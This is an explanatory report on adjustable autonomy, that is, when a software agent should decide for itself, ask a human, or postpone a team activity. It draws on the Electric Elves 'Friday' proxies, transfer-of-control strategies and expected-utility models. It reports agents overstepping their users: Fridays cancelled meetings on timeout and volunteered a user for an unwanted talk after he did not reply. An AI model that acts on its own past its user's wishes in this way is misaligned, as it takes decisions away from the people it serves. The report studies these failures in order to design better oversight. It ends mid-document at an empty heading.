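# Delaying or rearranging a joint activity to give a human time to decide: coordination changes in agent teams

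## Why asking the user and waiting is not enough in a team

Adjustable autonomy is the area of artificial intelligence research that studies when a software agent should make a decision itself and when it should hand the decision to a person. Most of the early work dealt with one agent and one user, so the agent only had to weigh how much better the person's decision would be against how much the interruption would bother them. In a team, other people or agents are often waiting for the same decision, so the agent must consider them too. It can also rearrange what the team is doing, such as delaying a meeting by 15 minutes, to give the person longer to answer.

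In the standard case, an office meeting is about to begin and one of the people who should attend is missing. The agent that manages her calendar has asked whether she is coming, but she has not replied, and her colleagues are already arriving. If the agent wrongly tells them that she is on her way, they wait for nothing. The meeting may break up without reason if it wrongly says that she is not coming. If the agent says nothing until she answers, her colleagues still wait, and nobody knows for how long. Postponing the meeting by fifteen minutes disrupts everyone's afternoon a little, but it leaves open whether she will attend.

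Researchers worked on this case around 2000, and the problem has returned with today's AI agents, which can keep working while their users are busy. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a question to the user as pending until the user answers it or the agent finds the answer and withdraws it, with separate costs for notifying, answering and waiting. Its literature review includes a 2002 article on handovers that the agent can revise when the human is slow to respond. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that the same kind of planned handover could govern when a modern agent acts, asks, seeks authorization or returns control, provided the underlying models account for whether the human is available.

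### The problem in general terms

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe wrote in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002) that nobody had yet defined the problem formally for teams. Their definition has six parts, ⟨A, α, ρ, ≍, d, E⟩.

A is the agent. The team has a *joint activity* (α), something its members do together that succeeds only if their parts fit. The agent has a *role* (ρ), the part of the joint activity it is responsible for. *Coordination constraints* (≍) are the requirements on how the roles fit together. The members may have to act at the same time, act in a fixed order, or keep within a total cost. Performing the role requires a *decision* (d), and E is the set of people and agents who could make it. E usually includes the agent and can include people who have no part in the joint activity.

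In the meeting case, the joint activity is attending the meeting, with the constraint that everyone attends at the same time. The agent's role is to make sure its user arrives when the meeting starts. Either the user or the agent can decide whether she will attend, but she will usually decide better because she knows what she intends to do.

The agent aims to make the joint activity succeed, and it should choose the action with the highest expected utility for the team, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. It can take two kinds of action.

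The first is a *transfer of control*, in which the agent gives someone in E the right to make the decision, or takes that right back. It can do this at any time and any number of times. Scerri and colleagues assume that the agent does not know exactly when an answer will come or how good it will be. Sometimes the agent does not even know whether the other party is aware of having been given the decision, as when it asks by email and cannot tell whether anyone has read the message.

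The other kind of action is a *coordination change*, in which the agent asks the team to alter the constraints themselves. The team might delay a task, reorder several tasks, swap roles, or pursue the joint activity in a different way. A coordination change has drawbacks, so the agent should request one only when they are smaller than the *miscoordination cost*, which is what the team loses when its members' roles no longer fit together.

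Moving a joint activity is not always worthwhile. The same research group held a weekly meeting at which one member gave a talk, and the members' agents held an auction to choose the speaker. An auctioneer agent had to decide whether to close the auction or wait for more bids, which could arrive over several days. The human team leader could also make that decision, and might have reasons the agent lacked, such as not wanting the same person to present every week. The talk was supposed to go to the most capable willing person, with enough time left to prepare. Moving the meeting would have allowed more time, but Scerri and colleagues judged this too disruptive, compared with cancelling the meeting, to be useful. In practice, the agent could only wait, ask the leader or decide itself.

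### Electric Elves

Both examples are from Electric Elves, a system that the researchers built for their own office at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Its agents, about fifteen in all, ran day and night from 1 June 2000, with breaks for repairs and improvements. Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues report in their overview, *Electric Elves*, that nine of the agents were personal proxies, each for one person. Each proxy was called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant.

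The users were Milind Tambe and the members of his research group. USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* (2001), a university news item, calls them guinea pigs for their own software. They had first-hand knowledge of the problems they reported, but they were probably also more patient with a faulty assistant than an ordinary office would have been.

A Friday tracked its user's location using the calendar, computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and a GPS device outside it. When the user was missing from a meeting, or too far away to reach it in time, Friday messaged the user's phone or handheld computer to ask whether to cancel the meeting, delay it or let it go ahead without the user. It then passed the answer to the other attendees' agents, which notified their own users. The news item describes a day when Tambe went to the airport to collect a visitor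 and got stuck in traffic. His agent worked out from his location that he would be late and had the meeting postponed without any action from him.

The Fridays also ordered lunch and put their users forward for talks. Scerri and colleagues list four decisions in which a Friday had to settle how much to do on its own:

- whether the user would attend a meeting on time
- whether to close an auction for a role
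- whether the user was willing to take on an open role
- whether to order lunch, and what

They describe the decision about attendance as both the most frequent and the hardest. The sensors gave Friday some idea of where the user was but almost none of what she intended. Asking her would have settled the matter, but asking every time would have been a nuisance.

### Two decision trees and a time-out

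The first version of Friday learned from its user when to ask. Its designers took the approach from CAP, a meeting-scheduling assistant that had worked well for individual users. They used C4.5, a standard program that uses examples to build a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a classification.

While it was learning, Friday recorded about a dozen attributes of each decision, including the time and place of the meeting, how many people would attend and how senior the most important of them was. It asked the user what she would do and whether she wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. It learned one decision tree from the answers to the first question, to pick an action, and another from the answers to the second, to pick who should decide.

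Early tests looked good. In *Adaptive Agent Integration Architectures for Heterogeneous Team Members*, Tambe, Pynadath and colleagues took 58 real meetings from users' scheduling programs and randomly divided them five times into 36 for training and 22 for testing. As the number of training examples grew, the accuracy of the tree that assigned the decision usually rose to 91 percent, or 20 of the 22 test meetings, and then leveled off. Users' own answers were sometimes inconsistent for meetings of middling importance, which may explain some of the errors. The test measured how well the tree matched users' wishes about who should decide, but it did not cover what would happen when the tree rightly gave a decision to a user who then failed to respond.

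Once Friday had handed a decision to its user, it waited indefinitely for an answer. Chalupsky and colleagues describe users who would not let Friday make certain decisions and were then unavailable when those decisions were due. The other attendees went to the meeting room and waited for word from the missing user's Friday, but received none.

The designers then added a time limit. If the user had not answered after five minutes, Friday took the action that its first tree recommended. Performance improved, and the group put the system into continuous use, where it failed in ways that people remembered:

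- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the director of the division. It had generalised too far from its training examples.
- David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting, because the five minutes had run out and it had to choose something.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a talk that he did not want to give. It had asked him first. When he did not reply, it applied a wrong rule that it had learned from a handful of cases.

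The builders selected these few incidents and do not say how many decisions the Fridays made over the same period, so we cannot calculate a failure rate. In *Electric Elves*, a short paper from the first weeks of use, Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues put the number of wrongly cancelled meetings at "one or two". They also report successes, including meetings that Friday correctly postponed for people who were held up on the road and could not respond. The failures may well have been rare, but cancelling a meeting with the director is the sort of mistake that makes people switch an assistant off even if it seldom happens.

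The short paper's explanation is that C4.5 does not account for how serious different errors are. It counts wrongly canceling a meeting the same as wrongly letting one go ahead.

The time limit made this worse. Friday asked only about decisions that its second tree had assigned to the user, so the time limit could run out only on those. After five minutes without an answer, Friday knew little more than before, but it fell back on the first tree's decision, in effect treating the user's silence as permission to rely on that tree after all.

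Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that the decision trees might eventually have covered all the special cases, given a very large amount of training data. They also think a single learned rule can work perfectly well where response times and the harm from a mistake hardly vary between decisions. In an office, both vary. The same user answers quickly at her desk and slowly or not at all when she is out, and wrongly cancelling a meeting does far more harm for some meetings than for others.

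### Why each fixed choice fails

Other methods of the time had the same structure as Friday's second tree. They decided once whether to act or ask, and then kept to that decision. Some compared the expected utility of acting and asking, and others asked whenever the agent was uncertain or an error could do serious harm.

Asking a single user and waiting is often tolerable, because the delay falls mostly on her if she is slow to answer. In a team, the delay also falls on people who had no say in the handover and cannot end it. Acting at once spares them the wait but exposes them to a decision by whoever knows least about it. A better rule for choosing between waiting and acting would be of limited help, because either choice can go wrong after the agent makes it. For example, a phone may lose its signal, or the agent may be too busy with other work to decide in time.

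A coordination change postpones the moment at which the team needs the user's decision. If the agent moves a two o'clock meeting to a quarter past, the user can still decide, and the colleagues can spend the fifteen minutes at their desks. If the agent merely waits for an answer, the meeting stays at two and the colleagues' loss grows. A time-out also leaves the meeting at two and changes only who decides. If the agent decides, it settles the question, rightly or wrongly. Moving the meeting is certain to disrupt the team's schedules, however, and the user may still not answer.

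Scerri and colleagues think a delay would have helped with the research meeting and the unwanted talk, since it would have given the user longer to reply and done only modest harm. For the director's meeting, they think Friday should have explicitly weighed the harm a wrong cancellation would do.

Their scheme counts cancelling a meeting as a coordination change, so Pynadath's Friday made one when it called off the research meeting. That change altered the constraint but gave the user no more time, because it left nothing to decide. The ability to rearrange the team's activity is therefore not a safeguard in itself. Useful changes keep the decision open without disrupting the team more than it can tolerate. Making the time-out always postpone the meeting instead of cancelling it would not have been enough either, since one Friday, following a learned rule, delayed the same meeting almost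 fifty times.

### Writing a strategy down

The first version had no plan for what to do if the user didn't respond. Scerri and colleagues call such a plan a transfer-of-control *strategy*, a sequence of transfers of control and coordination changes that is fixed in advance. The agent follows the sequence until whoever has control makes the decision.

These strategies can be written with three letters. H means that the human has the decision, A means that the agent has it, and D stands for a coordination change. A number in brackets is a time limit, so H(5)A means that the human has the decision for five minutes, and the agent decides if there is no answer by then. When the letters appear without numbers, as in HA, each transfer is assumed to happen at the best possible time. The article often uses e, for any entity other than the agent, where this report uses H.

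HDHA is the shortest strategy that does what the meeting case seems to require. Suppose the meeting is at two o'clock and Friday asks its user at ten to two, giving her the decision (H). At two she has not replied, so Friday moves the meeting to a quarter past and has the other Fridays tell their users (D). She still has the decision (H), now with more time to make it. If she has not replied by, say, ten past, Friday decides itself (A). This strategy appears as eDeA in the article.

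The agent does not have to turn to the user first. In ADH, it tries to decide, finds that it cannot do so in time, postpones the activity, and then turns to the user.

In this notation, the first Friday followed H whenever it had learned to ask, and the repaired one followed H(5)A. In Scerri and colleagues' mathematical model, the repaired version does well when Friday decides about as well as the user, and very badly when the user's decision is worth ten times as much as Friday's. This agrees with what happened in the office, but they built the model after the failures and with them in mind.

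H, A and H(5)A are three of many possible strategies. A strategy starts by giving someone the decision, and any mixture of handovers and coordination changes can follow. With two possible deciders and one kind of coordination change, there are 54 different sequences of exactly four steps, even before choosing the times. Many are pointless, such as asking the same person four times in a row. Which of the others is best depends on how soon the user is likely to answer, how fast the colleagues' losses grow until she does, and how much they lose from a postponement.

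## Estimating the answer time, the cost of waiting and the price of a delay

Scerri and colleagues compare strategies using four inputs: the quality of each party's decision, the chance of an answer by a given time, the cost of waiting, and the size and price of a coordination change. The agent combines these into one expected utility per strategy, so everything except the chance of an answer has to be in the same unit. Any unit works, but person-minutes are convenient for meetings, since eight people who wait ten minutes lose 80 person-minutes.

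To test how a wrong input affects Friday's choices, the group computed its best action in each of 2,800 situations that can arise around a meeting. They then changed one input at a time and counted the situations in which Friday would ask its user, delay the meeting, or announce that the user was or was not coming. Rare and common situations count equally, so the counts show the direction of an effect better than its size in daily use.

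### Decision quality

*Decision quality* is the expected value to the team of a particular person's or agent's decision. The designer estimates it from the possible outcomes, their values and their probabilities. Suppose Friday is wrong three times in ten when it announces that its user is on her way. Each mistake keeps eight colleagues waiting for ten minutes, so the expected loss is 24 person-minutes. If the user misjudges her own arrival one time in twenty, the expected loss is 4, so her decision is worth 20 person-minutes more than Friday's. With forty colleagues instead of eight, the gap grows to 100, although neither's accuracy has changed. In Electric Elves, the gap also widened with the importance of the meeting, from almost nothing to the tenfold difference at which H(5)A does so badly.

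Quality also changes with time. A user can predict whether she will make a meeting more accurately ten minutes before it than a day before, so an agent that asks too early may get a worse answer. The agent that ran the auctions for research talks made better decisions as bids came in, especially if one bid stood out. But the group's formulas treat quality as constant for any single decision, which suits questions about fixed facts or preferences better than questions about where someone will be in an hour.

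The agent's error rate is fairly easy to measure. Each time the user decides, the agent can record what it would have decided, and the designer can later compare both decisions with what happened. Designers can easily forget to check the user's decisions too. Friday's calculations treated every answer as correct, so they predicted that a user who asked for a fifteen-minute delay would always arrive on time for the postponed meeting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* also assumes correct answers.

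Recent evidence on people who supervise AI agents makes this doubtful. In a survey of software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7 percent believed they read agents' permission requests carefully, and 33.6 percent said they skim them. People probably overstate their care. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22 percent from the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. The data cannot rule out that the agents' code improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

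An agent asks and waits too often if it overrates its user, and acts alone when it should have asked if it underrates her. Friday's behavior was most unstable when the group varied the value of the meeting without the user. That value affects both Friday's decision quality and the payoff from each announcement, so small changes could alter Friday's action in many situations. The group used a value in a stable range, but warns that the value may not fall in such a range in other applications.

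### Answer time

The second input is the probability that the person will have answered by time t. Scerri and colleagues give three averages for Electric Elves:

- five minutes when Friday asked through a dialog box on the user's workstation
- one hour when it asked through a handheld computer
- two days when the question was whether to give a research talk

How much a postponement helps depends on these averages. If answers arrive at a constant rate, a fifteen-minute delay gives a 95 percent chance of an answer from a user at her desk, 22 percent from a user with a handheld, and about 0.5 percent for a talk invitation. An agent that uses one average for all three cases will therefore postpone activities when a fifteen-minute delay is unlikely to help.

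Reply times also vary from person to person. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) analyzed 16 billion emails among more than two million Yahoo users. The median reply time was about 13 minutes for teenagers, 16 for adults up to 35, 24 for those up to 50, and 47 for older people, according to Mother Jones' *Half of Emails Are Answered in 47 Minutes or Less* (2015). A designer should keep separate records for each person, channel and kind of decision where there are enough cases.

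Those records must include unanswered requests, because averaging only the answered ones makes users seem quicker to respond than they are. They must also exclude answers that no person gave. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that connects a language model to its tools and its user, describes how the program answers any open requests with "cancel" when it closes for a restart. The agent then reads this as a refusal.

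When Scerri and colleagues raised the expected answer time, the number of situations in which Friday would ask barely changed at first, fell quickly over a short range, and then leveled off. The drop came at longer answer times when asking was easy, for example through a dialog box instead of a phone message. An estimate of the average answer time that is wrong by half therefore does little harm far from the drop but changes most of Friday's behavior close to it.

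### Memoryless and heavy-tailed answers

Scerri and colleagues assume that answer times are *memoryless*, meaning that the chance of an answer in the next minute is the same however long the user has been silent. The chance that the user stays silent for longer than t minutes is then e^(−t/m), where m is the average answer time. They call this a reasonable approximation for people who move around during the day.

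If answer times follow an exponential distribution with an average of ten minutes, the chance of an answer in the next fifteen minutes is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78 percent, whether the agent has just asked or has already waited two hours.

Suppose instead that the chance of silence beyond t minutes is 10/(10 + t). Half of the answers still come within ten minutes, but a few take extremely long, which makes the distribution *heavy-tailed*. If the user has been silent for t minutes, the chance that she stays silent for another fifteen is (10 + t)/(25 + t), so the chance that she answers in that time is 15/(25 + t). That is 60 percent at the start, 27 percent after 30 minutes and 10 percent after two hours.

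The difference can reverse the decision about a delay. Suppose the user's decision is worth 100 person-minutes more than the agent's, and postponing the meeting by fifteen minutes costs the team 40. Ignoring the cost of waiting, the memoryless agent expects to gain 78 from the delay at any moment, so it will always postpone. With heavy-tailed answers, the expected gain is 60 at the start, which is enough to justify the delay, but only 27 after half an hour, which is not. To have a 78 percent chance of an answer after half an hour of silence, the agent would have to postpone the meeting by about two hours and twenty minutes. A delay is therefore worth most early on, and a long silence is a reason to stop postponing.

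Answer times can have heavy tails even if each user's answer times are memoryless in each place. In Electric Elves, users took an average of five minutes to answer at their desks and one hour when out with a handheld. If an agent thinks its user is equally likely to be in either place, the chance of an answer within fifteen minutes is 59 percent. If no answer comes in that time, the agent should conclude that she is almost certainly out, and the chance for the next fifteen minutes drops to 27 percent. Friday avoided part of this problem by using sensors to track the user's location, which an agent without such sensors has to infer from the lack of an answer.

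Measured reply times do not fit the memoryless curve. IDM's *Email habits in the age of information overload* reports that about half of the replies in the Yahoo study came within 47 minutes and nearly 90 percent within a day, and that the most common reply time was two minutes. The medians by age cannot be combined into an overall median of 47 minutes, so the two sets of figures probably count different emails. If replies were memoryless with a median of 47 minutes, fewer than one in a billion would take longer than a day, but more than one in ten did in the study.

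The best recent figures come from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026). *TraceLab* collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the AI coding agents Claude Code or Codex, and measured how long the developers took to send their next message. The table compares these figures with a memoryless curve and a heavy-tailed one that have the same median.

| Share of messages sent | Measured | Memoryless | Heavy-tailed, 1.4/(1.4 + t) |
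|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 90% | 20.6 minutes | 4.7 minutes | 12.6 minutes |
| 99% | 13.9 hours | 9.3 minutes | 2.3 hours |

The measured tail is heavier than either curve. An agent that has just finished its turn can be 90 percent sure that the developer will reply within about 20 minutes. If no reply has come by then, the agent can be 90 percent sure only of getting one within almost 14 hours of finishing its turn. The average wait, 46.7 minutes, is more than thirty times the median, and hardly any actual waits are close to it.

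Other logs have the same pattern. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) covers 35,037 coding sessions. Their pauses ranged from seconds to overnight, but most lasted one to ten minutes. In *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026), the typical gap between turns was a little over two minutes in two services, but one session resumed after 7.9 days.

None of these logs separates answers to an agent's question from new instructions. A developer who returns after 14 hours may have had nothing to ask for. Nobody was waiting for her in a meeting room either, and people with waiting colleagues probably answer faster. The logs also leave out sessions that nobody returned to, so long waits look rarer than they are. They do suggest why long waits occur. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* that users tend to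 switch to something else while an agent works. Someone who has moved on may not see the agent's question for hours.

A designer can estimate the chance of an answer directly from past requests, without a formula. For example, the designer can calculate what share of the requests still open after 30 minutes were answered in the next 15. If there are too few cases, a heavy-tailed distribution of answer times is the safer guess for an agent that cannot see where its user is.

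### Many requests to one person

The agent's own questions also affect the answer time. Scerri and colleagues modeled one isolated decision and left the rest to future work, but noted that a user with many decisions to make is less likely to answer any of them promptly.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* models this queue. Several agents share one person, who is available in each period with a fixed probability and answers at most one question when she is. If she is available in one period out of four, a single question takes four periods on average, and the last of four waiting questions takes sixteen. A postponement long enough for the first question may be too short for the last, so an agent whose teammates are waiting needs to know what else its user has to answer. The model still assumes that her availability in one period does not depend on the last, so she is as likely to be available in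 the next period after a long absence as after a short one.

Real queues seem to behave at least as badly. The reviewers studied by Yu and colleagues took a median of 3.9 hours for their earlier reviews and 13.5 hours for their later ones, which may reflect a growing backlog. IDM reports that Yahoo users who received more email in a day replied to a smaller fraction of it, so a heavy load can lead to no answer instead of a slow one. The reviewers also commented less as they went on, so a busy person's answers may be both later and worse. If so, the estimates of answer time and decision quality should change together.

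### The cost of waiting

The *wait cost*, W(t), is what the team has lost by time t because nobody has made the decision. In the 2002 model it never falls, and it stops growing at a deadline. For a meeting, the deadline could be when the attendees give up and leave. For a research talk, the wait cost grows much more slowly, because the loss is the speaker's preparation time.

The simplest estimate multiplies the number of people waiting by the minutes they wait, so the loss grows linearly with time. Scerri and colleagues thought that the loss accelerated the longer attendees waited, and that it was much larger for big meetings than for small ones. They modeled it with an exponential curve, although they say that a polynomial would also have worked and that the exponential made the mathematics cleaner. Postponing is worthwhile in fewer situations when wait costs grow slowly, so a designer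 who assumes exponential growth when the true loss is linear will move meetings too readily.

For software agents, the cost of waiting may not rise at first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* assigns each unfinished task a fixed cost per period, higher if the task is urgent, but lets the agent carry on with any work that does not depend on the answer. The open question causes no delay until that work runs out, so the designer has to estimate how much other work the agent and its teammates have left.

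The cost of waiting also depends heavily on the setting. Of the 20 deployed systems examined in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), only five needed to respond in real time, and some of the others collected requests and handled them overnight. In those systems people wait for agents, but the same differences apply when a team waits for a person. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* reports that four of the five harnesses it tested wait indefinitely for an approval, which amounts to setting the cost of waiting at zero. That may suit a lone developer who has gone home for the night, but not a team whose other members cannot proceed.

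When Scerri et al. raised the cost of colleagues' waiting time, the number of situations in which Friday would ask a human rose and then fell. If the cost is low, a wrong announcement does little damage, so Friday can decide alone. If it is very high, Friday cannot risk waiting for an answer that may not come, so it again decides alone, even though its decisions are poor. A designer who sees an agent rarely ask therefore cannot tell from that alone whether its estimate of the cost is far too high or far too low.

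### The size and price of a delay

The *size* of a coordination change is how much time it gains. If Friday delays a two o'clock meeting by fifteen minutes, the model treats the team's loss from waiting at two o'clock as what it would have been at 1:45 without the delay. The real size can be smaller than the delay on the calendar, because colleagues who have already walked to the meeting room still lose some of those fifteen minutes.

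The *price* is the loss to the team from the change itself, which it incurs at once whether or not the user then answers. In Electric Elves, the price varied about tenfold between meetings. It was low for a small informal meeting among colleagues and high for a lecture with a full room at five on a Friday afternoon. The Friday agent calculated it from the number of attendees, the length of the delay, the time left until the original start, and the number of earlier delays. Each delay raised the price of the next.

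A delay disrupts people less if they hear about it an hour ahead, when they can still rearrange their afternoon, than if they hear at the door, after they have interrupted their work. The new meeting time also matters, and some users barred their agents from moving meetings into the lunch hour.

A delay mostly burdens the other attendees and anyone whose next appointment shifts as a result. The user whose silence caused the delay gains time from it, so her satisfaction is a poor measure of that burden. A designer should ask the attendees instead, for example by having them rate past postponements against minutes spent waiting. Each Electric Elves user had an agent that could move the others' meetings, so users both caused delays and were affected by them. In an office where only the manager has such an agent, the other attendees can't move meetings in the same way, and the manager may never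 learn how much the delays burden them.

The Friday agent that moved one meeting almost fifty times was in effect using a delay price of zero. Too high a price also does harm, though less visibly. As Scerri and colleagues raised the price, Friday delayed meetings less and more often told the team that its user was not attending, which left her less time to get there. Friday asked her most often at middling prices, because at very low or very high prices it could be confident on its own about whether to move the meeting.

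## Comparing acting, waiting and postponing

Once the agent has its four inputs, it can calculate each strategy's value to the team. In the model of Scerri and colleagues, a decision's value is its quality minus what the team has lost by the time someone makes it. Because the agent does not know when the user will answer, it calculates the expected utility over all possible answer times.

The calculation needs a few symbols, with time counted in minutes from the moment the agent asks:

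- QH and QA are the quality of the human's decision and of the agent's.
- p(t) is the rate at which answers arrive at time t, and S(t) is the chance that the user is still silent then.
- W(t) is the wait cost at time t, and L is the deadline after which it stops growing.
- T is the takeover time, at which the agent stops waiting and decides for itself.
- d, v and c are the time, size and price of a delay.

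### Building up the four strategies

If the agent decides at once (A), the team gets the agent's decision, and the only loss is from the delay so far. The model assumes the agent needs no time to decide.

EU(A) = QA − W(0)

If the agent asks and waits for as long as it takes (H), the team always gets the human's decision, but the delay may do a lot of harm. The integral covers answers that arrive before the deadline, and the last term covers the case in which none arrives by then.

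EU(H) = ∫(0 to L) p(t) × (QH − W(t)) dt + S(L) × (QH − W(L))

In HA, the agent waits for the user only until time T. If the user has not answered by then, the agent decides, and the team has lost W(T) by waiting.

EU(HA) = ∫(0 to T) p(t) × (QH − W(t)) dt + S(T) × (QA − W(T))

HDHA needs a new expression for the wait cost, because a delay changes how the team's losses grow. By time d, the team has lost W(d), and a delay cannot recover that. It does set the clock back by v minutes, so from then on losses grow as they did from d − v onwards. At a later time t, the clock stands at t − v, and the team has lost a further W(t − v) − W(d − v). Adding the price gives the total:

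C(t) = W(d) + W(t − v) − W(d − v) + c

The expected utility of HDHA uses W(t) until the delay and C(t) after it:

EU(HDHA) = ∫(0 to d) p(t) × (QH − W(t)) dt + ∫(d to T) p(t) × (QH − C(t)) dt + S(T) × (QA − C(T))

The user keeps control of the decision throughout the delay, so the second H does not require another message. The 2002 article sometimes shortens the strategy to eDA for that reason.

The article's running text gives two terms of the model the wrong signs. It subtracts W(d − v) and adds W(t − v), which would make the team better off the longer it waited. The signs are correct in the general equation for eDeA on the next page and in the worked-out version in the appendix, so an implementation can be based on either.

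### A worked example

Suppose the human's response time is memoryless and averages ten minutes, the human's decision is worth 10, and the agent's is worth 2. The wait cost is the one Scerri and colleagues used, W(t) = 0.2 × e^(0.2t), which doubles about every three and a half minutes. It starts at 0.2 and reaches 4 after 15 minutes and 81 after 30. The deadline comes after 60 minutes, and a 15-minute delay reduces the team's value by 2.

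Deciding at once is worth 2 − 0.2 = 1.8.

Asking and waiting has an expected value of about −151. The user fails to answer within the hour in only one case in 400, but the team then loses more than 32,000, which accounts for half of the expected loss. No real meeting could make its attendees lose thousands of times what the decision is worth, so the exact figure reflects the choice of an exponential curve more than what happens in a real office. A strategy without a takeover would still do badly under milder curves that keep getting steeper.

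For HA, the integral simplifies to 10.2 − 8e^(−T/10) − 0.4e^(T/10). The second term shrinks as the agent waits longer, because the user is more likely to decide, and the third grows with the cost of waiting. Taking over at 15 minutes balances the two best and is worth 6.62. Taking over at five minutes, as Friday did after its first repair, is worth 4.69. Taking over at half an hour is worth 1.77, slightly less than never asking.

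With rounded numbers, the expression for HDHA is 10.2 − 8e^(−T/10) − 0.02e^(T/10) − 0.38e^(d/10) − 2e^(−d/10). The best plan, with a value of 7.66, is to postpone at 8.3 minutes and take over at 30 minutes.

| Strategy | Human decides | Expected quality | Expected wait cost | Expected price | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.80 |
| H | 100% | 10.00 | 161.2 | 0 | −151.2 |
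| HA | 78% | 8.21 | 1.59 | 0 | 6.62 |
| HDHA | 95% | 9.60 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 7.66 |

The delay gives the user more time and also lowers the expected wait cost. If she still hasn't answered at half an hour, the team has lost 7 in total, including the loss from the delay itself, instead of 81. The sign error described above matters here, because the signs in the article's running text make an answer at half an hour worth 10.9, more than the decision itself, when the correct value is 3.

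The expected penalty for postponing is 0.87 instead of 2 because the team incurs it only if the user is still silent at 8.3 minutes, which happens in 44 percent of cases. This also makes the delay worthwhile at penalties well above 2. As the penalty rises, the agent should wait longer before postponing, so it postpones less often. The two strategies break even at a penalty of about 5.1, when the agent would postpone at 13 minutes in 27 percent of cases.

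### When to take the decision back

The article's first lemma concerns strategies that end with the human in control. Adding a final step in which the agent decides (A) improves such a strategy if, at some moment before the deadline, the expected loss from continuing to wait for the human exceeds the difference in quality between the human's decision and the agent's. Otherwise the agent should leave the decision with the human permanently.

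In the example, the difference in quality is 8. At the moment the agent asks, the expected cost of waiting until the user answers is 161, so the strategy should end in A. The formula printed in the article gives only 80, because its integral stops at the deadline and omits the case where the user still hasn't answered. The formula also needs rescaling for later moments, because the agent then knows that no answer has come so far. Neither correction changes the decision here, where the cost is about twenty times the difference in quality, but they could if the two were close.

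The lemma shows that the agent should eventually take over, but not when. In the example, its condition holds from the first minute, yet the agent should wait 15 minutes. Scerri and colleagues suggest finding the best time by differentiating the expected utility and setting the result to zero. If the user's response time is memoryless, the agent should wait as long as the next minute adds less to the wait cost than the chance of an answer in that minute times the gap in quality. The user answers at a rate of 0.1 per minute and the quality gap is 8, so another minute of waiting is worth 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 to the team. The wait cost is growing by 0.8 per minute at 15 minutes, so the agent should decide then. With a 15-minute delay, the wait cost reaches that rate of growth 15 minutes later, which moves the takeover from 15 minutes to 30.

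The rule also explains when an agent should wait indefinitely. Suppose the wait cost grows by a steady 0.5 per minute and answers are memoryless. Another minute then always adds 0.5 to the cost and is always worth 0.8, so if the agent was right to wait for the first minute, it is right to wait for every later one. If the cost grows by a steady 1 per minute instead, the agent should not have asked at all. Under these assumptions, the agent should either decide at once or wait until the user answers, so a time limit is never the best choice.

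*When Should AI Agents Ask?* makes both assumptions. Its agents cannot guess, but waiting for a limited time and then guessing would not have helped them. In its model, an agent with more work to do while it waits can be better off asking sooner.

Waiting indefinitely makes sense only if reply times are memoryless, which measurements do not support. With the heavy-tailed reply times described earlier, where S(t) = 10/(10 + t), the chance of an answer in the next minute is about 1/(10 + t), which falls as the silence continues. If waiting loses a steady 0.5 per minute and the gap is 8, the agent should take over after six minutes. A time limit therefore makes sense even when the loss per minute stays constant.

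An early deadline has the opposite effect. If the attendees in the worked example gave up after 20 minutes instead of 60, waiting indefinitely would be worth 7.24 and would beat taking over at 15 minutes. Waiting beyond 15 minutes would do little further harm, so the agent may as well hold out for the human's better decision. This result relies on the model's assumption that the human's decision keeps its full value after the deadline. That may be true of a decision about a purchase, but an answer about whether she will attend is worth little once everyone has left.

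### When a delay pays

Under the second lemma, the agent should add a delay if doing so reduces the expected wait cost by more than the delay itself costs. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out the other benefit of a delay, which is that the agent can wait longer before it has to decide.

In the worked example, suppose the agent postpones at 8.3 minutes but still takes over at 15. If the user is silent when the agent postpones, the delay saves an expected 1.90 in wait costs, which is less than the delay's own cost of 2. Postponing at any other time does no better, so by the lemma's test the agent should not postpone. But if the agent also moves the takeover to 30 minutes, the user is much more likely to make the decision. At the point of postponing, this is worth a further 2.5 after subtracting the cost of the extra waiting, so the delay is worth 4.4 in total, more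 than its cost of 2.

In the example, a delay is worth making at a cost of up to 1.9 if the agent considers only the wait cost, and up to 5.1 if it also reconsiders its takeover time. A designer should therefore optimize each strategy's timings before comparing the strategies, because adding a delay to an existing plan without changing the rest will make delays look worse than they are.

The article then applies the lemma to the exponential model and prints a formula for the saving. Let ρ be the rate of answers (0.1 in the example) and ω the rate at which the wait cost grows (0.2). The printed saving is

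−(ρ − ω) × ω × ρ × e^(−(ρ−ω)d) × (1 − e^(−ωv))

Everything after the first bracket is positive, so the result is negative whenever ρ is larger than ω, that is, whenever answers come faster than costs grow. Taken literally, an agent with a quick user should never postpone, even at a tiny price. That cannot be right, because a delay moves the team to a cheaper part of the curve and can only reduce the wait cost. Working through the integral again for a takeover at T gives

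ω² × (1 − e^(−ωv)) × (e^(−(ρ−ω)d) − e^(−(ρ−ω)T)) / (ρ − ω)

This is positive in both cases, because the two differences change sign together. The printed version multiplies by ρ − ω instead of dividing by it. If the user answers in two minutes on average and the agent postpones as soon as it asks, the correct saving is about 0.13, but the printed formula gives −0.03. In the worked example, the correct saving averaged over all cases is 0.83, but the printed formula gives 0.004. An agent that used the printed formula would almost never postpone.

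### Why the user's speed matters

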